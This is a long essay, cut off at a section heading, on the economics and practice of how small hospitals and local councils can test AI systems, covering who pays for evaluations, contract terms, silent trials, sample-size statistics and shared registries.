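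The gap is wider when the people harmed are not the deployer's customers. Health insurers choose the AI they use to review requests for treatment, while hospitals and patients deal with wrongful refusals. In a February 2026 letter to the US health department, the AHA cites a survey in which 62% of doctors thought insurers' AI was increasing refusals of necessary care. It also cites a survey of insurers in 16 states, in which only 23% of the insurers told hospitals and doctors how and when they used AI. The AHA represents hospitals, which are often in dispute with insurers, and neither figure measures how often the AI is wrong. But a hospital that doesn't know an insurer is using AI can't ask for its test results.

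### Why good developers struggle to prove it

*The Market for "Lemons"*, a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof, describes a related problem with used cars. Suppose half of all readmission models work and are worth $30,000 a year to a hospital, while the other half are worthless. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay at most $15,000 a year. If a working model costs $20,000 a year to build and support, its developer will leave the market. Only worthless models remain, and a hospital that realises this won't pay for any of them.

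Real markets seldom collapse completely, but developers still have little reason to spend money on quality that buyers can't see. Using the system may not reveal its quality either. If the 25-bed hospital has 60 readmissions in its first year with the model instead of the usual 72, the cause could be the model, the nurse or luck. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capabilities as a "credence good", the economists' term for something whose quality buyers can't directly assess.

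A developer with a good model can publish its test results. Buyers could then assume that developers that don't publish have something to hide, which would push those developers to publish too. This sometimes works, as it did with Epic's second sepsis model. It fails when the developer and its buyers define the outcome differently, as they did with Epic's first sepsis model.

It also fails if a developer can test its system at ten sites and publish only the best three results. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) models the same problem mathematically in the bond market. When sellers pay for ratings and can choose whether to reveal each one, they buy too many and investors learn too little from them. Having sellers pay is efficient in the model if they must disclose every rating. Dave and colleagues simulate an AI market with selective reporting, in which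 a developer's published score can rise but never fall.

Small deployers are probably the worst affected, because a bad result from a rural hospital could lose a developer sales to large health systems, while a good one might win it only a few small contracts.

### Who could pay for the test?

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909, and for decades the agencies sold their ratings to investors in thick manuals. In the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead. Nobody has established why they switched, according to White's *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis*. One explanation is that cheap photocopying let investors read the manuals without buying them. Another is that the agencies realised issuers needed ratings, because regulators restricted banks to highly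 rated bonds.

**Subscriptions from deployers** would run into the photocopying problem, since one subscriber can forward a test report to the other 19 hospitals. Some information would leak even if nobody forwarded the report. *De-regulating Markets for Financial Information* (Kurlat and Veldkamp, 2011) points out that investors can partly infer from a bond's price what better-informed investors know. Similarly, a small hospital can watch which model its larger neighbours buy and renew, which costs little money but shows only what suits those neighbours.

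**The developer** avoids free-riding. It sells to all 20 hospitals, so it can pay $50,000 for a test and add $2,500 to each contract. But it wants a good result, and it can choose a tester likely to provide one.

Bond ratings show how much it matters who pays. Standard & Poor's (S&P) started charging issuers in 1974, four years after Moody's. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. The rise occurred only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

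*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same switch and found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, so higher ratings are not necessarily worse. Issuers may have shared more private information with an agency they had hired. A tester hired by an AI developer might likewise get access to the model and its error logs, which an outsider would not get.

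White argues that concern for their reputations kept the agencies honest for about thirty years. They had thousands of clients, so losing one did little harm, and ordinary bonds were simple enough for outsiders to spot a bad rating. In the 2000s the agencies started earning much more from complex mortgage securities, which came from a few banks that could threaten to take all their business elsewhere. Senator Carl Levin, who led an inquiry into the agencies, reported in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) that they later cut most of the subprime mortgage securities they had rated AAA, the top grade, to junk status, including 93% of those issued in 2006 and 91% of those issued in 2007. In one email, an S&P analyst complained of having to "massage" the numbers "to preserve market share".

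The eventual losses were smaller than those downgrades suggest. The World Economic Forum's *What role did credit ratings play in the 2008 crisis?* (2018) summarises research by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig on mortgage securities without a government guarantee. By the end of 2013, AAA securities issued between 2006 and 2008 had lost about 2.3%, and those backed by subprime mortgages had lost less. But Levin puts the expected loss on a AAA investment at under 0.05%, so a 2.3% loss is more than 40 times what investors had reason to expect.

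A laboratory that tests clinical AI could easily end up in the same position as the mortgage raters. If most of its income came from a few large record suppliers, it could not risk losing one, and few outsiders would have the data to catch a lenient test. Dave and colleagues note that independent evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for their work, covering access to models, payment that depends on results, and when evaluators should step aside. Disputes over funding have also troubled the Coalition for Health AI's plans for testing laboratories.

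A **liability insurer** that covers all 20 hospitals would benefit from fewer claims at each of them, so it could pay for one test without worrying about free-riders. But it would save money only on harms that lead to claims. A patient who returns to hospital because the nurse didn't call will rarely sue, and a farmer turned down by a faulty credit model may never find out why.

Taxpayers can fund a test whose results everyone can use. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes public institutes that would maintain tests of the most advanced AI, with legal protection from the companies whose systems they evaluate. A rural hospital that wants to know about its own readmissions would learn little from such general tests. A public body would also have to choose which of many systems to test without paying customers to show how much each result is worth.

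Public money could go to deployers instead. The AHA wants payments for AI tools to cover the time clinicians spend checking the tools' output, as well as maintenance and testing after installation. How the government pays would matter a great deal to small hospitals. In the earlier example, a first-year evaluation cost $26,300 at both the large system and the 25-bed hospital. A payment of $1 per patient would give the large system $67,000, more than twice its cost, and the small hospital $600.

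### The auditors of Gujarat

A tester can take money from the organisations it tests and still be honest if those organisations can't choose the tester or set its fee. The best evidence comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there with a high potential to pollute must have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Under the existing system, each factory chose its auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). This was generally less than proper measurements cost, so some auditors probably didn't take them all.

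The researchers and the state's pollution regulator placed about half of 473 factories under a new system for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for auditors whose readings were furthest from the colleges' to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

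Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles. The colleges checked a sample of these factories and found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits, and the new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better people.

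The factories' emissions also fell by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and the reductions came from the worst polluters, which faced the heaviest penalties. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state. Software chose the auditor, and the factory paid a fixed price.

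The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers warn that the effect could weaken over time, for instance if the people who repeat the measurements started colluding with the auditors.

In a similar scheme for AI, developers would pay into a fund, an outside body would assign the laboratory, and a second laboratory would re-read a fifth of the patient charts. But Gujarat's factories were legally required to submit an audit and risked losing their water and electricity if they didn't, and about 30% still submitted none in a typical year. Few AI developers or small deployers face any comparable duty, so random assignment could make testers report more honestly but would not make anyone buy tests.

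### Can competition, contracts and liability do the job?

Some economists think public intervention can make matters worse. White argues that regulating rating agencies raises their costs, keeps out new competitors and protects large incumbents. He would rather stop requiring banks to rely on ratings, so that bond buyers could choose their own sources of information. Cole and Cooley conclude that reputation can keep ratings sound whoever pays for them, and that regulators' reliance on ratings has probably distorted them more than the choice of payer has. (Cooley once sat on the board of managers of S&P's financial services company.) Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

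Recent evidence supports the warning about regulation. US life insurers must hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings, so they benefit from high ratings on the bonds they own. Xuelin Li, Simon Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School studied private ratings, which only the issuer and a few investors can see. According to Institutional Investor, they found that privately rated bonds were twice as likely to suffer a serious loss of value as publicly rated bonds with the same grade. KBRA, itself a rating agency, challenges the study's methods and interpretation in its *Private Credit*. If the finding holds, making the buyer pay does not guarantee honest ratings when the buyer needs a good grade to satisfy a regulator. A hospital that needed a certificate before it could use an AI system might also look for a lenient laboratory.

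But White's case for less regulation depends on who the buyers are. Most bond buyers are professional managers at financial institutions, who can do their own research or hire someone to do it. The 25-bed hospital has no analyst and little money to hire one.

Small deployers can still benefit from improvements that large ones demand. Epic released an improved sepsis model the year after Michigan published its critical results, and any hospital using Epic's records system could benefit from it, though a small hospital has little patient data to tune it on. It is unclear whether the criticism caused the improvement.

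Somebody would still have to measure the model's performance even if a contract in theory replaced the test, with the developer promising a certain level of performance and refunding the fee if the model fell short. Such a contract would cost a good developer little and a bad one a lot. Suppose the developer promises the 25-bed hospital a refund if the AUROC over a year's 600 discharges is below 0.70. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, a model whose true AUROC there is exactly 0.70 would fail about half the time by chance. If the contract lowered the threshold to 0.65 to protect the developer, that model would fail only about 8% of the time, but a model with a true AUROC of 0.65 would pass half the time.

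Guarantees work better for things a small hospital can measure reliably, such as whether scores arrive on time or whether the average predicted risk is far too high. A developer could also promise an average result across all its small customers, but they would have to pool their data.

Liability has a similar weakness. If developers had to compensate people their systems harmed, they would have more reason to test. But a patient would have to show that the model performed badly and that this caused the harm, which may require the test that nobody ran. The AHA says that unclear liability already discourages hospitals from adopting AI, and that developers sometimes treat parts of their algorithms as proprietary, which makes flaws harder to find. Liability could also discourage testing, because a hospital that finds a fault and keeps using the system has created evidence against itself.

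### The cost of going without

A small organisation that can't test a system may decide not to use it. The AHA writes that many hospitals without the staff to oversee AI have not deployed any. This avoids the harm from a bad system but also gives up the benefits of a good one.

In the example of the 20 hospitals, the model was as likely to fail as to work, so a hospital lost nothing on average by refusing it. Suppose instead that good results from similar hospitals raise the chance that it works to 80%. A hospital that adopts it untested can expect to gain $12,000 (80% of $20,000, minus 20% of $20,000). A test would raise that to $16,000, so the test is worth only $4,000. If all 20 hospitals refuse the model because they can't test it, together they give up an expected $240,000. A rule banning untested systems would cause the same loss unless somebody also paid for the tests.

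The answer changes if a failure does more damage. If a faulty model would cost a hospital $100,000, adopting a model untested would lose $4,000 on average, even with an 80% chance that it works. The hospital should then wait, and a test would be worth $16,000 to it. A tool that drafts appointment reminders may therefore be worth trying without a formal test, while one that decides which patients a doctor sees first may not be.

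## What can a small organisation test with the means it has?

A clinic that can spare 30 staff hours a year can find out whether an AI system fails badly, though it can't repeat Stanford's audit. It will get the most from those hours if it ranks its systems by the harm an error could do, asks the developers for evidence and settles the contract before it tests anything. It can then run a system without acting on the output, read a random sample of that output, and afterwards track a few simple measures.

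### Ranking systems by possible harm

A small organisation first needs to list the AI systems it uses, since AI often comes built into ordinary software. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025), written for US state and local governments, has a checklist for recognising AI, which includes whether the vendor's marketing uses words such as "personalized" or "adaptive". The handbook reserves full review for medium- and high-risk systems.

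Suppose a town council finds that it has four AI systems, which transcribe meetings, answer questions about bin collections, translate letters and flag benefit claims for fraud checks. For each system, the council can ask how bad an error would be, how many people it would affect and whether anybody would notice in time. A resident who gets the wrong bin day will complain, but a family whose rent money stops during a fraud check may never learn that a model flagged them. The council should spend most of its testing time on the fraud model and some on translated letters that contain legal deadlines. It can leave the transcripts to whoever already checks the minutes.

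### Asking for evidence and writing the contract

The 25-bed hospital should ask the readmission model's developer for results from every hospital of similar size, including poor results. It needs to know how many readmissions each test included, how the developer defined them and which version of the model it tested. Developers often have little to send. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports on a study of 1,357 FDA-cleared AI devices. Only 2.5% had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness.

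Some vendors are also reluctant to answer questions about their products. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, the city's privacy staff ran into this problem, as did other agencies. About 50 agencies met in November 2023 and formed the GovAI Coalition, which now offers a standard AI FactSheet for vendors to complete. A small council can send this form instead of writing its own questions, but it still relies on the vendor's own answers.

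A small buyer has the most influence before it signs. Three contract terms matter most for testing:

- Test access: the developer runs the model on the hospital's 600 past discharges and hands over the scores before any fee is due.
- Notice of changes: the developer gives, say, 30 days' warning of a new version, and the hospital may test it first or leave without penalty.
- The right to publish: the hospital may share its results, good or bad, with anyone.

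Such terms are uncommon in government contracts. The Federation of American Scientists classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida. About 77% were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency, such as audit rights and reporting, and 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability, including bias testing. But the City of Everett got stronger terms in its contract with the company Govstream. Its *AI Supplemental Terms* override any conflicting terms and make failure to comply a material breach. Buyers without a lawyer who knows AI can start from model clauses. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists sets from the EU, the Australian government and the GovAI Coalition.

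US hospitals already have part of the right to publish. Developers of certified health record software may not use "gag clauses" to stop customers from discussing matters such as usability and security, according to ONC (2022), the federal health technology office. This protection extends to screenshots and video but applies only to certified software, so a hospital that buys a separate note-writing tool should include the right to publish in the contract.

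### How McLeod Health compared four products

The most detailed recent account of product testing outside academic medicine comes from McLeod Health, a nonprofit group of seven hospitals in North and South Carolina. With more than 1,200 clinicians, McLeod is far larger than a rural clinic, but it has no dedicated research staff. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, 2026) describes how McLeod chose a note-writing system.

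McLeod began with four vendors. Its staff wrote 15 scripts for common visits in family medicine, cardiology and general surgery, and added difficult accents, interruptions and relatives who contradicted the patient. Hospital leaders and clinical staff played the patients, and three physicians conducted the visits over two days in a conference room. Three vendors recorded them live and handed over their unedited notes immediately. The fourth worked from recordings, and McLeod later dropped it over price and contract problems. Twenty-five evaluators then ranked the notes without knowing which vendor produced them. Vendor 1 got 57 points, vendor 2 got 44 and vendor 3 got 25.

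The top two vendors then demonstrated how their products worked inside McLeod's Epic record system. Nearly 20 physicians saw both demonstrations, and 90% preferred vendor 2, which had more features but lower-ranked notes. The technical reviewers agreed. McLeod cancelled a planned side-by-side trial and gave vendor 2 a 90-day pilot.

In the pilot, the median time spent on a note fell from 2.8 minutes per appointment to 2.0. After-hours documentation fell from 5.6 hours to 3.6 over four weeks, though chance could not quite be ruled out. Frost projected $2,629 in extra revenue per clinician per month. Only $379 would come from billing for more complex visits, and the rest would come from seeing more patients. McLeod's leaders, however, had asked clinicians to use the saved time to cut their evening work. Patients also gave better ratings for listening and trust.

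These gains probably overstate what an average clinician would get. McLeod picked clinicians who were already efficient at documentation, and the analysis covers only 23 of the 39 who used the tool, leaving out those who used it too little. The study had no control group. The vendor invited Frost to join its advisory board after the paper was submitted.

A more serious gap is that McLeod did not audit the notes from real visits during the pilot. This omission is common. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) examined six published evaluations of such tools and found that they mostly measured time and satisfaction. None systematically compared the AI's notes with notes written by people.

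Frost gives no total for staff time. The comparison would have taken 310 hours before the pilot began if each evaluator spent eight hours at the simulations and two hours reading notes, and 30 physicians spent an hour at each demonstration. This estimate excludes the actors' and organisers' time.

A five-doctor clinic could do a much smaller version. A doctor and a receptionist act out five 15-minute visits while two products record. Three colleagues then read the ten notes, spending about ten minutes on each. Including five hours to write the scripts, this takes under 13 hours of staff time. The readers should count errors as well as rank the notes, which is easy because the scripts contain the right answers. If each script has ten essential facts, a product that misses ten of the 50 is probably worse than one that misses two, but a difference between three and five could easily be luck.

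### Running a small silent trial

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025, but no formal guidelines for running them. Most of the trials reported technical measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer checked the AI's output against what was true of the patients.

A small hospital should do the opposite, because it has too few cases to estimate AUROC precisely but can easily check individual ones. In four weeks the 25-bed hospital discharges about 46 patients. Each Friday, a staff member can check whether every patient got a score before going home, compare the model's inputs with five patients' charts, and count the calls the nurse would have needed to make. If ten of the 46 patients have no score, the hospital has found a fault without any statistical analysis.

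Approval for a silent trial can also be simpler, because nobody acts on the output. In an NHS lung cancer project, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, local governance teams could approve the silent trial as a service evaluation.

### What a sample of 60 notes can show

Very small tests can expose gross failures. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, tested vendors' AI note-writing tools on the same two simulated consultations. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the tools from all 20 vendors the agency later approved made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, nine invented information, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

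The test worked, but accuracy counted for only 4% of a vendor's score and had no pass mark, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Vendors also produced their notes offline, so they could have run each recording several times and sent the best result. McLeod's live sessions largely prevented this.

Once a tool is in use, a random sample of real notes is a better test than scripts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians generated 7,545 notes and reviewed 356 of them. They found omissions in 18% of the reviewed notes and invented information in 11.5%. In 19 notes (5.3%), an uncorrected error could have caused serious harm. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed.

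Physicians took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the review form, not counting the time to read the note. But they relied on their memory of their own visits, so they could miss anything they had forgotten. Comparing 60 notes with recordings instead would take 18 hours at Canvas's rate of 18 minutes per visit.

Suppose a clinic reads 60 randomly chosen notes and finds no serious errors. Nearly 5% of all its notes could still plausibly contain one. If the true share is p, the chance of finding none in 60 is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. The rule of three gives a quick approximation. After n cases without an event, the upper 95% limit for the true rate is about 3/n, which here is 3/60, or 5%. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it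 for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

A clinic that produces 3,000 notes a year could therefore find no serious errors in its sample and still have almost 150 across the year. The table shows what the clinic would probably catch by checking 60 notes.

| True rate of serious errors | Notes affected per year | Chance that 60 notes include at least one |
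|---|---|---|
| 20% | 600 | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 300 | 99.8% |
| 5% | 150 | 95% |
| 2% | 60 | 70% |
| 1% | 30 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 6% |

These figures assume that the reader spots every error. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers judged whether care had harmed patients, and on average they recognised about 65% of the true cases. If the clinic's reader also catches about 65% of errors, the upper limit after finding none in 60 notes rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

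The clinic also learns little about small groups from this sample. If six of the 60 visits used an interpreter and all six notes had no errors, the error rate for such visits could still be as high as 39%. The clinic can draw a separate random sample of 30 interpreter visits, which would lower that upper limit to about 10% if none of the notes had errors. It should report that result separately, because adding the extra notes to the main sample would distort the overall error rate.

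### A rule for stopping

The clinic could read five notes a week for 12 weeks, rather than all 60 at once, and stop early if the results are bad. It should decide in advance which results would make it stop. Otherwise staff will explain away each error or want to stop at the first one, depending on whether they like the tool.

Clinical trials have long used such rules. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the plan for a trial of a vein-widening procedure in people with multiple sclerosis, set 4% as the highest acceptable rate of serious adverse events. The method treats every possible rate as equally likely at the start and updates this with each patient. The investigators have to consider stopping once there is at least a 90% probability that the true rate is above 4%. The clinic can use the same thresholds for notes:

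| Notes read so far | Serious errors that trigger a pause |
|---|---|
| 13 to 27 | 2 |
| 28 to 44 | 3 |
| 45 to 61 | 4 |
| 62 to 79 | 5 |

If 10% of drafts contain serious errors, the clinic has a 77% chance of pausing by the 27th note and a 92% chance by the 60th. If only 1% do, it has about a 3% chance of pausing needlessly within 60 notes. At the Davis rate of 5.3%, slightly above the ceiling, it would pause a little more than half the time.

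During a pause, clinicians write their own notes while somebody works out whether the errors share a cause, such as one type of visit or a recent update. The clinic has to decide beforehand who can order the pause. A single error that harms a patient should trigger a pause, whatever the error count. 4% may be too high for a tool whose drafts nobody checks.

### A few signals to monitor

After the first 60 notes, the clinic can read fewer and watch figures that the software already collects. One such figure is the share of words that physicians change in each draft. At Davis, the median was 9%, and 15% of the notes had no edits. A fall in editing could mean that the drafts have improved or that physicians have stopped reading them, so the clinic should read a few unedited notes whenever the figure changes. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 2% to 69%, so it is more useful to compare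 each physician with their own past than with colleagues. Because of technical problems, Davis had this figure for only 960 of its 7,545 notes, so the contract should guarantee access to it.

For the readmission model, the hospital can count missing scores and flagged patients each month. If it has 50 discharges a month and the model usually flags 30% of them, the number flagged will vary by chance but fall between 9 and 21 in most months. A count of four probably means a data feed has failed or the developer has changed something. The hospital should also compare predicted with actual readmissions once a year. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* includes a free template with spaces for how often to monitor, who is responsible and whether to notify the other party of significant changes.

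### Test software from the record supplier

Suppliers of health record systems have begun to offer software for testing AI locally. In May 2024 Epic released a free, open-source suite whose main program is seismometer. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems* reports that the suite automates collecting and matching data, which Epic describes as the slowest part of validation. The suite then shows a model's performance by age, sex, race and other characteristics. It works on other companies' predictive models as well as Epic's. The first version could not test generative AI, but Epic has since added a tool for assessing AI-written patient summaries.

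This could save a small hospital many hours, but somebody still has to set it up. Epic's *Getting Started* guide says that local validation means linking the model's inputs and outputs to patients' characteristics and outcomes, and it provides example code notebooks for data scientists. The known early users are large academic systems. Duke and the University of Wisconsin planned to study the suite, and *Epic's Open-Source Tool Designed to Help Evaluate AI Models* (Gamble, 2025) reports that Michigan Medicine used it on its sepsis model.

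Critics see a conflict of interest when a company that sells AI models also supplies the test. Epic's Corey Miller replied that the software is "completely agnostic to any of our code". Anyone can inspect the program, so Epic could not easily rig the calculations. The greater risk is in the choices made before the calculations, such as which outcome to count and which scores to include. If a hospital had tested Epic's first sepsis model using Epic's own definition of sepsis, the model could have received a misleadingly high AUROC even if the software calculated it correctly. Epic also decides which kinds of AI the suite covers and when.

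Many hospitals now depend on Epic for both the AI model and the software that tests it. Wachter writes in *Damn it, they're good* that more than 85% of Epic's health-record customers use at least one of its AI tools, partly because the tools are so easy to switch on. A small hospital can still use the free testing software safely if it first writes its own definition of the outcome and checks the labels against about 30 patient charts.

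### When to wait or decline

Some AI systems may cause harm too rarely for a small organisation to measure. Suppose a clinic wants to use one to advise callers whether they need an ambulance, and would accept at most one dangerous mistake in 500 calls. By the rule of three, the clinic would need 1,500 calls without a dangerous mistake to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. At 400 calls a year, that would take almost four years. The clinic should decline the system unless the developer can show results from a large test on similar callers.

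Declining also makes sense if the developer refuses test access or notice of changes, or if nobody has time to read the output. Waiting is better when the missing evidence is coming, for instance from similar hospitals already testing the product. The hospital can set a date to reconsider and avoid a long contract until then. A note-writing tool is easier to try, because the clinician who was in the room can correct the draft before filing it. Ekstrom supports continued use of such tools, with safeguards, where an organisation has shown the benefit locally.

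The Open Contracting Partnership (2026), a nonprofit that advises public buyers, warns that "AI might not be the best fit" and tells them to start with the problem they want to solve. The 25-bed hospital wants to prevent readmissions, and it discharges about 12 patients a week. If a call takes ten minutes, its nurse could phone all of them in two hours a week, and the hospital would not need the model. The calls would take about 100 hours a year, less than the average Stanford audit took.

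## Can organisations share the work of testing?

To test a readmission model, a hospital needs a written procedure, data from enough patients and someone who can do the analysis. Twenty small hospitals that use the same model could share all of these, or they could share only their results. The work left for each hospital depends on what the group shares.

| What the group shares | What the 25-bed hospital gets | What it still has to do |
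|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Some of an experienced analyst's time | Provide the records and decide which errors matter |
| Test protocols | An outcome definition and analysis code | Run the test |
| Results | The model's accuracy at the other 19 hospitals | Work out whether those hospitals are similar |
| Data | A test that covers every hospital's patients | Convert its records to a common format |

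### Expertise

A small hospital can notice that a model isn't working as expected without knowing why. *Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net* (Balu and Hasan, 2025) describes a model at Duke University that predicts sepsis in children. It had an AUROC of 0.82 on old records and 0.86 on later ones. Duke then ran a silent trial on 1,475 encounters over two months. The team expected two alarms a day and got 30, because the model flagged almost every patient in the emergency department within an hour of arrival.

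The cause was label leakage, meaning the old data contained traces of the outcome the model was supposed to predict. When the team retrained the model without one processing step, its AUROC on the old records was still 0.78, but another measure, which reflects how many of the alarms are right, fell from 0.48 to 0.01. A hospital without an analyst could count 30 alarms itself, but it would probably need outside help to find the leak.

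The Health AI Partnership, a US network of more than 22 health care organisations and other partners with close ties to Duke, tries to provide such help. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes its pilot programme for small providers, which began in 2024 with money from philanthropists. The programme supports a community hospital in North Carolina and four community health centres, in California, Arizona, Texas and Minnesota. Two sites chose to use note-writing tools, two chose products from their health record suppliers, and one chose an FDA-approved device. Experts from larger organisations hold monthly sessions on good practice and office hours for individual questions. *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* compares this kind of network to telestroke programmes, in which specialists at stroke centres advise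 rural hospitals.

Each site still needs its own team. Gulamali and colleagues recommend a project manager, IT staff, analysts, a clinician who promotes the project and a senior executive who can commit money, though outsiders can fill some of these roles. If five people at the 25-bed hospital each spent two hours a month on the programme, they would spend 120 hours a year in total, slightly more than the average Stanford audit took. The network's guide to checking AI for unequal effects on patients is free, but Balu and Hasan note that using it takes expertise, technology and staff effort.

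Small hospitals could also buy help. *Bridging the Gap Between Developers and Implementers in Health AI* (2025), a viewpoint in JAMA Health Forum, proposes "third-party enablers" that would support health care organisations with training, adherence monitoring, local governance and evidence generation. An enabler serving 20 small hospitals could use the same analyst and much of the same code for all of them. This is a proposal, with no measured effect to report.

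Newton's Tree, a London company, already offers something similar. It sells hospitals a platform for running and monitoring AI from different developers. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried the company's monitoring service on two chest X-ray products at two large NHS trusts, using old images. The researchers, some of whom work for the company, concluded that the service was feasible, but even these large trusts had trouble with it. The platform kept its raw data for only 30 days, and the team extracted one trust's data too late, so two of the three parts of the analysis cover only the other trust.

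### Protocols and contracts

A written protocol costs almost nothing to copy, and reusing one can save a lot of work within a single organisation. Before Duke tests a model, its staff build "groupers", which gather the various codes for the same laboratory test, drug or diagnosis. For a model of serious complications in childbirth, they reused 310 groupers and wrote 12 new ones, according to Balu and Hasan's figures. For the children's sepsis model, they reused 108 and wrote 73. Another hospital would save less, because it may record the same blood test under different codes.

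Local governments have shared documents on a much larger scale. The GovAI Coalition has more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies, Government Technology reports. San José founded the coalition, and volunteers do much of the work. San José's city council has voted unanimously to turn it into an independent nonprofit. Jonathan Behnke, San Diego's chief information officer and a member of the coalition's board, told San José Spotlight that dedicated staff could then devote more time to members.

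The GovAI Coalition reports that by August 2025 its members had written AI policies from its templates, submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts and shared over 50 examples of how governments use AI. A cooperative contract lets other agencies buy on terms that one agency has negotiated. If a large city negotiates the right to test a benefit-fraud model before paying, a town council with no AI lawyer can get the same right.

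The town would still have to run the test, because none of these documents measures how well a product works. We also can't tell from membership figures how many agencies have used the templates to check anything. But according to City of San José's *Join the Coalition*, the coalition admits universities and nonprofits, so a small council might find a partner there able to run a test.

### Results

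Radiology has the most developed system for sharing results. The American College of Radiology launched a registry called Assess-AI in late 2024 to monitor imaging AI after hospitals start using it. Suppose a rural hospital uses AI to look for bleeding in the brain. For each scan, software at the hospital sends the registry the AI's result, some information about the patient and the scanner, and the radiologist's report with identifying details removed. A language model reads the report and records whether the radiologist found bleeding. The registry calculates how often the AI and the radiologist agreed, and compares the hospital with the national average and with similar sites, such as other rural hospitals.

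According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the fee is $1,500 for a practice with up to five radiologists and up to five locations, and $12,500 for one with more than 55 of each. A practice with two radiologists would pay $750 per radiologist, while a group with 100 would pay $125. But $1,500 is only the cost of 15 hours of staff time at $100 an hour. New members of the college's registries also pay a one-time fee of $500. The first year is free for organisations that enrol in ARCH-AI, the college's recognition programme for good AI practice, according to the college's *Interest Form*.

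The hospital has to connect the software to its imaging and reporting systems and check that it removes patients' details properly. In *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), two of whom work for the college, expect staff to spend most of their later time on it when something changes, such as a scanner upgrade or a new version of the model. They also point out that thousands of imaging facilities already send data to the college's other registries, so many have the software or an older version they can upgrade.

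A high rate of agreement can be misleading. If a hospital does 1,000 head scans a year and 50 of them show bleeding, an AI that never reports bleeding will agree with the radiologists 95% of the time. An AI that finds 45 of the 50 cases and raises 60 false alarms will agree only 93.5% of the time, although it is far more useful. The hospital therefore has to calculate agreement separately for scans with and without bleeding. The registry's software lets staff open the scans on which the AI and the radiologist disagreed. The second AI would produce 65 of these a year, which would take about 11 hours to review at ten minutes each.

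Radiologists can also agree with an AI because they trust it too much. In the NHS study, readers accepted or rejected the AI's findings on chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other, even though neither product changed. Luis and colleagues suspect growing automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. A registry that measures agreement would record this rise as an improvement. The college calls the findings it extracts from reports "surrogate ground truth" because a language model infers them and no radiologist has labelled them.

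The registry covers 12 uses of imaging AI, including the detection of brain bleeds, collapsed lungs and neck fractures, according to the American College of Radiology (2026). It can't help with a readmission model. It monitors products already in use, so the college still tells sites in its new guidance to run their own acceptance test before they start using a product.

Few small organisations seem to have joined so far. In Radiology Business's article *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, Dana Smetherman, the college's chief executive, said that small and rural practices should have the same access as large ones. At that time, four health systems were fully live in the registry and dozens more were signing up. ARCH-AI had 22 health systems with 965 facilities, an average of 44 each. A rural hospital may find very few similar sites to compare itself with.

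Some registries share less information. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes the Royal College of Radiologists' list of AI products and where hospitals in Britain use them. The list contains basic product details rather than monitoring data, but a small hospital can use it to find other hospitals to contact about a product.

### How federated evaluation works

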